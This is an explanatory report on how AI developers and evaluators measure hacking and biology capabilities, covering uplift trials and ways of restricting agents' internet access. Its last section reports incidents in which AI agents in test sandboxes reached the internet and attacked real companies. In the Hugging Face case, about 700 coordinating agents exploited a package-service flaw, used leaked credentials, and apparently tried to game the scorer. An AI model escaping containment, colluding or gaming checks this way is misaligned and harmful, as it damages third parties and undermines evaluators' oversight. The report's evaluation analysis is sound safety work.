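Even a test that doesn't describe the flaw usually includes the hint that one exists. *PACEbench* (2025), another test of hacking ability, criticizes this "assumption of guilt" in capture-the-flag tasks. CyberGym's level 0 has the same limitation, because every program in it has a flaw.

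A search for unknown flaws in current software avoids this hint. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

This count is strong evidence that the model can find flaws, but it can't be turned into a pass rate because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contains. Another model might find 30 because it is better, because it ran for longer or because it searched a less carefully tested part of the program. Evaluators can measure a pass rate on a fixed set of past flaws, but the model may remember those from training.

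The pattern in the Firefox results seems to differ from the one Fang and colleagues saw in GPT-4. Opus 4.6 could find new flaws in the browser, but when Xiao and colleagues gave it 18 fixes, it produced a working exploit for only one. For this model and this target, exploiting flaws seems to have been harder than finding them. The two tasks are only loosely comparable, because the search for new flaws took two weeks and the exploit test allowed a few tries with a fixed budget. Browsers also have stronger protections against exploits than most of the web software in the 2024 study. Still, a rule-out claim can no longer rest on the assumption that a model will fail unless somebody tells it where the flaw is.

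### Teaching a model to browse

Most evaluators give a model tools but don't train it to use them well. OpenAI did both before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not build one like it from scratch.

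The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on tasks where the model could reason, search the web and read the results before continuing. They included browsing because OpenAI's earlier work found that it substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk.

Removing refusals alone could change a score completely. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the full training, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The zero accurately measured how the released model behaves, but it would have been useless as evidence of what the model could do after someone retrained it.

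Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, ran four more tests with them. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It also outperformed DeepSeek R1 without browsing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the rest.

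OpenAI concluded from this that gpt-oss remained below the company's threshold for high biological risk, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. It also concluded that releasing the model would add little to the risk from open-weight models that people could already download.

OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. To get some idea of what browsing could add to an open model, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. It is a sensible but imperfect substitute, because Perplexity designed it to answer customers' questions, while OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically on biology.

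This unfairness strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little risk. If the model was only three to five points ahead with better preparation, its lead over an equally prepared rival would probably have been smaller, and might have disappeared. Using the same numbers to argue that DeepSeek R1 was safe would be misleading, because nobody had tried as hard to bring out its abilities. The comparison with rivals also doesn't support the claim about the absolute threshold, which relies heavily on the comparison with o3 and therefore on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below the threshold.

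OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues saw a large closed-book effect because they tried to remove nearly everything on the topic. Halving the text probably leaves most facts somewhere in the training data.

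Browsing helped much less with hacking. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag tasks with a command line and a browser, and blocked sites that contained solutions. The model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Its score on professional-level tasks rose by less than the margin of error. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, which more information would not fix.

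The researchers also tested gpt-oss and o3 on five simulated networks, and neither model completed any of them without hints. A browser helps most when a task depends on facts the model lacks, as many of the biology questions did. In the networks, the models had to choose and carry out a long series of actions, and hints about those actions helped more than web access.

Tools can also change the gap between models, as they did on the chart-reading test Chartography. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of Meta's open coding model CWM, gives one score per model on WMDP-Bio. CWM scored 78.1%, and three other open models scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. The report concludes that CWM is on a par with or below similar models. That may be true of what the models know, but CWM's deficit of five to eight points could shrink if all the models could search. In *Deep Ignorance*,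 a much larger deficit nearly disappeared once the models had the right abstract.

### Why weak elicitation gives a lower bound

An attacker can try many prompts, tools and training methods and keep whichever works best. Lin and colleagues account for this by defining the recoverability of removed knowledge as the highest expected score over every permitted tool and strategy. An evaluator can test only some of those strategies, so apart from random error, the evaluator's result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

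Suppose a model scores 10% on a test without tools, 25% with a browser, and 40% after training with the browser. An evaluator who stops before the training will report 25%, which is correct for that setup. This result supports the claim that the model can achieve at least 25%, but to rule out a dangerous capability, the evaluator would also need evidence that the model can't score higher.

Evaluators can make an upper limit more plausible by trying more ways to raise the score and showing that it stops rising. Wallace and colleagues tried several additions to their hacking setup. They trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful runs and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods raised the score by more than four points. For biology, they ran the model several times on each question and took the most common answer, which did not help either.

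This is useful evidence, but all of these methods used fairly simple agent software. Wallace and colleagues point out that other researchers have gotten better results from systems that keep better track of progress and divide work among several agents. Wallace and colleagues also had few training examples in some areas, and none of real zero-days. A plateau in their results may therefore reflect only the limits of their setup.

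Letting a model try each task repeatedly is a simpler way to raise its score. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking tasks at least once. The estimate extends a fitted curve well beyond the data, so the true number could be very different. Someone searching open-source code on a private machine can tolerate hundreds of failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed in a live system usually can't.

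Consistency matters for the same reason. When Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 tries at crashing Firefox through each of the 18 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. Three tries are probably enough to show that Mythos Preview can crash Firefox through those seven flaws. But if a model succeeds on a flaw only once in 50 tries on average, three tries would miss the ability about 94% of the time.

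A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the passes are genuine and the model had no help that an attacker would lack. GLM-5.3's 78.8% on CyberGym is reasonable evidence that the model can reproduce at least that share of the flaws when given a description of each, but the score is not a lower bound on how many it could find on its own.

The bound also applies only to the task in the test. Mythos Preview's eight Firefox exploits worked on the browser's JavaScript engine running by itself, and an attack on a user would also have to get past the full browser's protections. With better tools or more tries, the model might have exploited more than eight of the 18 flaws in the engine, but more tries on the same test would not show how many of those exploits would work against a complete browser.

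## Trials that compare people using AI with people using only the internet

Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much an AI model helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone. One group has a model and the internet, a comparison group has only the internet, and both attempt the same tasks. A model's score can't show this difference. For example, gpt-oss might answer a biology question correctly and still be no help to an attacker who could find the same answer on the first page of search results.

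### What the comparison group can use

Uplift depends on the comparison group as much as on the model. Suppose that one person in 100 can complete a task with no resources, 10 in 100 can with the internet, and 12 in 100 can with the internet and a model. The internet and the model together make success 12 times as likely as it is with no resources, but adding the model to the internet produces only two more successes per 100 people. The second comparison is the relevant one for misuse because attackers already have the internet.

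Information that anyone can easily find should add nothing to uplift, even if it looks alarming in a transcript, because the internet-only group will find it too. The exception is a trial with a tight time limit, where a model can help just by finding the information faster.

"Only the internet" has also become harder to define, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Ordinary web use therefore includes a language model unless researchers block it. A trial that blocks all AI tools for the comparison group measures the uplift from AI as a whole. To measure what a new model adds for people who already have older ones, researchers would have to let the comparison group use the older models. OpenAI's argument that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk was about this narrower uplift.

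### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

If a share p₁ of people succeed with the model and a share p₀ succeed with only the internet, the difference is p₁ − p₀ and the ratio is p₁/p₀. Some papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Here are all three for two invented tasks:

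| | Internet only | With a model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Easier task | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Access to the model adds 10 successes per 100 people on either task, but the ratio of success rates makes the model look much more helpful on the hard one. The difference in success rates is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of additional successes. The ratio's maximum also depends on the comparison group. If 60% succeed without the model, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, even if everyone using the model succeeds.

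When a model helps, the odds ratio is larger than the plain ratio of success rates. The gap is small when success is rare and grows as success becomes more common. A reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a plain ratio will overstate the uplift.

### Novices answering biology questions

Early trials found little uplift from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. In an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, people using GPT-4 answered questions about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurately than people using only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model.

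Newer models produced a very different result on a computer-based test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of tasks. Ten people from mostly nonscientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between the AI and internet-only conditions from one task to the next. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, each in one condition only. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

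People in the model condition could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, several Claude models and others, and could request one Gemini Deep Research report an hour. People in the comparison condition could use the internet but no language models, and had to switch Google to its "Web" results to avoid AI summaries.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the plain ratio is about 3.5 and the difference about 12 points. That is still a large effect, and the group with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. Four of the results show how much it varied:

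| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A coding task about DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix problems in virology experiments. Each question lists between four and 10 statements, and the test-taker has to pick every correct one. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with 10. The novices in the comparison group scored 5.1%, which may be little better than guessing, even though they had up to 90 minutes per question and could search the whole web. They were unable to find or use whatever the web contains about these problems.

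Experts also took this test. They could use the internet and any other resource except language models and colleagues, and they averaged 22.2%. Chan and colleagues give almost the same figure, 22.1%, for virologists answering questions within their own specialties, compared with 43.8% for the best model when the test came out. Because the experts could look things up, memory alone doesn't explain their low average.

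Novices with models beat the experts on this test and on two of the three other task sets with an expert baseline. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had at least three times as long. The extra time could explain a lead of five or six points over the experts, but not the whole result, since novices without models had as much time and scored 5.1%.

### When the model does better alone

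Models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using them scored 42.2%. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

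The trial probably understates what a novice could achieve on questions like these, because copying a good model's answer would have worked better. But novices had no reliable way to know this. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Copying is also riskier when a wrong answer would waste weeks of work.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth between people and models is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but 18 questions are weak evidence for this. A score of 27.8% is five right answers, about one more than the best model got.

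### Flaws in the access rules

A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted online in full, so one more right answer on Humanity's Last Exam could easily have come from the internet. This is search-time contamination with a person doing the searching. The researchers asked participants not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions.

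Both groups could use the web, so copied answers could have raised both scores. If they raised both by the same amount, the difference between the groups would be unaffected, but the ratio would be too low. Copying could bias the comparison with models working alone more, because finding an answer online would have raised only the human score.

The access rule caused a different problem in Long-Form Virology, a multistep design task and the only set on which models did not help. Both groups received the key published paper and had up to two hours to study it, so the task mostly tested understanding of the paper and removed the literature search that a model might have helped with. The lack of uplift is therefore weak evidence about whether models would help people who had to find the paper themselves. The abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* had a similar effect, nearly erasing the gap between filtered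 and unfiltered models.

Models working alone did not receive the paper, but they had web access and tools, and consistently found relevant literature. The comparison with humans was still uneven, so none of the rankings on this task deserve much weight. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for each refusal. The instructions for humans also left out a section worth three of the 10 marking criteria in the last part, so the researchers marked people on the other seven.

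The ban on AI in the comparison group relied partly on trust. The researchers logged all use of their own platform but could not rule out that people used a model elsewhere. Most participants who answered written questions worked on site for hourly pay with no bonus for good scores, so they had little reason to cheat. Any secret AI use in this group would have made the measured uplift too small.

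The main result holds despite these flaws, because the largest gaps on written questions came from the two virology and pathogen tests. The researchers had not found the answers to those tests online, and neither test came with a key paper.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. The research organization Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

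From June to August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked independently on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The access rules were much stricter than in Zhang and colleagues' trial. Both groups could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read forums and social media but could not post, email or message anyone, so they could not ask outside experts for help. Firewalls on the network and the study's laptops blocked the internet group from using all known AI tools, including AI summaries on search pages. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with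 the usual safety classifiers switched off.

A firewall could not control what participants did at home. The researchers prohibited them from studying the tasks outside the sessions, and prohibited the internet group from getting help from AI. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI anyway. Excluding those four people did not change the conclusions, although others may have used AI without admitting it.

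The ban on human help keeps the comparison simple but makes it less realistic, because a real attacker could post questions under a false pretext. If both groups could do that, the measured uplift might be smaller, since the group without a model would have someone to ask.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

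| Share who succeeded | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five with the internet and four with models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

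The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. The 13.6-point difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was 17 points and met the standard (P = 0.025). Both P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage to the group with models. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. However, people with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average, which fits with a real benefit.

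Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before seeing the data. They estimated that models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%, and concluded that models are unlikely to make success more than about 2.6 times as likely.

An effect at the upper limit of 2.6 could still be large in absolute terms. If 10% of people could complete a task with the internet, the interval would allow anything from about 7% to 26% with a model. The participants with models also got further on average. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, with the last step in molecular cloning the only exception. But across all 153 participants, none of the differences in finished tasks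 was statistically significant.

### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier laboratory trial was too small to be conclusive, but it shows how help from staff can make groups harder to compare. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a common, harmless task with bacteria to 10 employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet.

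On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least this favorable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. The paper gives totals after the second attempt of four out of five with ChatGPT and three out of five with only the internet. But it describes only two successes in the internet group, one on each attempt, so that group's total should apparently be two.

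An expert also offered help to anyone who got stuck, so the internet group had access to more than the internet. Because its members failed more often, they may have received more of this help, which would make the uplift from AI look smaller.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to distinguish the groups well, and recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Hong and colleagues' trial shows the risk of making tasks too hard. If hardly anyone succeeds even with AI, the result depends on a handful of people.

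### Why the two main trials differ

Low completion rates explain part of the difference between the two main trials. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

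The laboratory trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 6.6% completion rate to about 23%, which is above the roughly 17% that corresponds to the upper limit of the trial's interval. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work, because they measure different things. This calculation therefore can't show how much less models help in a laboratory, but it does suggest that chance and a small sample don't fully explain the difference.

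Another reason is that participants had less to do in the written tests. An expert had already identified the problem and described it in technical terms, and most participants could ask a model directly for the answer. In the laboratory, novices first had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask and carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not recognize an incomplete answer or know what to ask next. A benchmark question supplies useful context, much as a bug description helps a model exploit a flaw.

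A lack of hands-on skill is another possible explanation, but it does not fit the pattern of results very well. Some laboratory techniques are hard to learn from text, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. However, models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on technique, and not at all with molecular cloning, part of which people can do entirely on a computer. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that models would raise success in cloning from 58.5% to 85.5%, and in cell culture only from 53% to 58%.

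A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, helps to explain this. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials for cloning. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory work.

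But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate at the laboratory stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the original 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice on a step that required no manual skill.

The 41% may be too optimistic for novices in general, since people who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only the group with models, so it does not show how much uplift would have increased with better advice. But it weakens the argument that novices failed mainly because they lacked practice. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak also warn biosecurity professionals against relying on lack of laboratory experience to prevent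 misuse. The internet group's 55% success rate in cell culture supports their warning for that task, but its low rates in cloning and virus production show that other parts of the work were still hard for beginners.

The results may also depend on how well people used the models. All participants received four hours of general training in using language models, but 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. Each person's total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. People who used models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR, notes that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it, so they may underestimate what a more practiced user could do.

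Both trials used much the same models from mid-2025, so the age of the models can't explain why the trials differ. It does limit what we can conclude from either trial about current models. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes found in the transcripts, and respond better to badly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better advice on old questions does not show that more people would finish the work.

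New models will probably keep arriving faster than laboratory trials can test them. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and METR counts four frontier models released while it was running. The organizer proposes a trial about every six months to check whether faster benchmark tests still predict what people can do. The University of Virginia is also using a $3.4 million grant to study how benchmark scores relate to laboratory ability, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

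### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics think these trials are wrong to test novices. Somebody with a biology degree can ask better questions, spot a bad answer and carry out basic techniques, and may need a model only to fill one or two gaps. On this view, trained people will become dangerous with AI before novices do, so a developer that waits for novices to succeed will get its warning too late. Some past attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, included trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

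The trials so far don't establish how uplift changes with training. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, while specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much models helped with cell culture, but nearly all their participants were near the bottom of the experience scale, so the result is not evidence about graduates or working scientists.

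The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose novices outnumber trained biologists by 1,000 to one and are equally likely to attempt an attack. A model that raised each novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points would then add as many successful attacks as one that raised every trained biologist's chance from 0% to 100%. A difference among novices too small for any trial to detect might therefore matter more than a large one among experts.

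This is a good reason to keep testing novices. But trained people could still gain a dangerous ability first, even if novices later account for most of the risk, so the two groups need separate trials.

Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices, who are easy to recruit and start from roughly the same level. Experts can range from a new graduate to a virologist with 20 years of experience. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare that person's two results. Half of the experts should use the model first, because anything they learn from it could help them with the second task.

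## Ways to restrict internet access during a test

In the laboratory trial, firewalls kept the comparison group away from AI tools. Evaluators use similar controls to keep AI agents away from test answers. Since several incidents in 2026, they also have to worry about keeping agents away from other people's computers. The main options, from tightest to loosest, are:

| Access rule | What the agent can reach | What the score measures |
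|---|---|---|
| No network | Files in its workspace | Work from memory and the supplied files |
| Software mirror | Also a local store of software packages | The same, with a programmer's usual tools |
| Fixed collection | A saved set of documents | Searching and reading, with the same sources for every model |
| Allowed sites | Only the websites on a list | Work with references the evaluator approved |
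| Blocked sites | Every website except those on a list | Work with the live web, minus known leaks |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before a chosen date | Work with the web as it was then, if the filter works |
| Open internet with monitoring | Everything | Work with the whole web, including any lookups that reviewers miss |

### Why evaluators opened the network

Agents often need to download software before they can start a task. CAISI used to run SWE-bench Verified with internet access for this reason, and installing packages was the most common use of the internet in its evaluations. Other evaluators ran the same benchmark offline. CAISI learned this from their published logs, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow internet access.

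AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI gave agents open internet access to make its hacking tests realistic, since a capable human attacker would have it. AISI also turned off the developers' misuse filters, which would have hidden some of the models' abilities. Both choices make sense for measuring the upper limit of a model's ability, but together they put hacking agents without misuse filters on the public internet.

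### No network, or only a software mirror

Evaluators cut off the internet by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no outside connection. The test loses little realism if the workspace contains everything the task requires. Otherwise, the agent may fail for lack of a package or manual, or the task may be impossible. In one OpenAI training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. Cutting off the internet also doesn't remove answers left in the workspace, such as a fix recorded in the git history.

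Evaluators sometimes leave internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The prompt said there was no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left a connection open. In four of these six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in logs that its first search had missed.

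The prompt's false statement that the models had no internet access probably made things worse, because it gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks telling the models they had access might have changed their behavior. In a statement about third-party tests, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models also attacked a real website after a similar mistake at Irregular. Evaluators therefore need to check that a sandbox is closed by trying to connect to the internet from inside it before the test.

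A software mirror is a local server that supplies packages, so agents can install what they need without browsing the web. But if the agent's task is to fix a program, a mirror with the latest version of that program may supply the fix, so the mirror should contain only versions from before the fix.

A package mirror can also become a way out of the sandbox. Some mirrors already hold a copy of the packages and need no outside connection, but others, like the service OpenAI used, fetch packages from the internet when an agent requests them.

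### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. OpenAI's first public account (2026) describes a highly isolated environment in which agents could only install packages through the fetching service.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package service on July 8 and reached the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained limited internal data and four private code repositories.

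METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the package service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

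METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags but expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the flags would have earned credit, and the scores could have been wrong even if every agent had stayed inside the sandbox. If METR is right about the motive, hiding the answer key better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. METR's reading of the motive is uncertain because its three investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyze more than 1,000 very long logs.

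Impossible tasks were a major cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may only be very hard, but METR also found that the agents looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Evaluators should confirm that each task has a solution before letting a persistent agent work on it for days.

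Monitoring produced warnings that OpenAI did not fully act on. On June 27, an alert led staff to agents misusing the package service during an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, after the agents' activity crashed it, and made some repairs. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the next day agents got out through a different flaw. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

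OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment. It now bars high-risk tests from connecting to the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a controlled service that supplies stored web pages for specific purposes. The sandbox and the wider system now have separate network controls, so one flaw should not be enough for a model to get out.

### Fixed document collections

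With a fixed collection, the agent searches saved documents and never contacts a live website. *CAFE* (2026), which introduces a training method for search agents, describes live search as more realistic but says its changing results make tests hard to control and repeat.

*BrowseComp-Plus* has 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and a collection of 100,195 web documents. To build the collection, the researchers gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for missing pages. To gather misleading documents, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into simpler ones and collected Google's results for those.

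Because every model can use the same documents and search method, evaluators can measure how much the search method affects scores. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a newer system that matches text by meaning. Claude Opus 4 rose from 15.5% to 36.1%. In a live-search comparison, some of this difference could have been mistaken for a difference between models.

This setup is less realistic than browsing because somebody has already gathered the evidence. An agent searching 100,000 documents that include the ones it needs has an easier job than an agent searching the whole web. The researchers also dropped 436 questions, mostly because they could not find, download or confirm enough evidence, so the remaining questions may be easier. In one respect the test was harder than browsing, because the search tool showed only the beginning of each document. For 13.5%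 of the questions, the answer did not appear in the beginning of any document labeled as containing it.

Larger collections reduce the first problem. *CORE* (2026) tests search agents on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia with about 6 million articles, and on a web collection of 553 million documents that other researchers built independently of the benchmark. An independent collection is a fairer sample of the web, but it may lack evidence for some questions or contain copies of the test. If the collection is fixed, evaluators can search it for such copies once and remove them for everyone. However, developers may train later models on a published collection.

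### Lists of allowed and blocked sites

With an allowed-site list, the network blocks connections to every site except those listed, while a blocklist blocks only the listed sites. If evaluators leave a useful manual off the allowed list, an agent may fail a task it could have done with the ordinary web, whereas leaving a leaked answer off the blocklist may let an agent pass by copying it.

A list of allowed sites makes a test less realistic, because evaluators must guess what an agent will need. CAISI plans to keep checking which sites agents try to reach so it can adjust its rules. A blocklist leaves most of the web available and suits tests of search itself, but it stops only leaks that somebody has found, which is why Anthropic had to update its blocklist for BrowseComp.

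Both methods work badly when a site hosts useful material as well as answers. GitHub, for example, has software that an agent may legitimately need and the fixes for many SWE-bench tasks. Search results may also show part of a blocked page, so a blocklist should filter those too.

### Date cutoffs

With a date cutoff, evaluators try to recreate the web as it was on a particular day. In a test involving a past software flaw, they might exclude everything published after the flaw was disclosed. Researchers also use cutoffs to test forecasting on past events, where an agent should see only what people knew before the outcome.

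In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on 393 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set the filters to return pages from before each question opened, then had a language model check about 100 pages per question for later information.

| Questions with at least one such page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
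|---|---|---|
| Major later information | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

When filtering by date, search engines often use a page's original date even if its content has since changed. For a question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a 2017 database that its owners had updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a link to a news story from December 2023. Sometimes the date on the page itself was wrong, so a second check of the dates would not have caught the problem.

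The researchers then measured how much the leaks helped gpt-oss-120b make forecasts. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with clean ones and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks.

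The effect on an ordinary test would probably be smaller. This experiment used only 93 questions, all with at least one page that revealed the answer, and the leaked pages came without the clean ones that would normally appear alongside them. But the clean pages hardly helped, so a large gain from date-limited search on these questions should raise suspicion of leakage.

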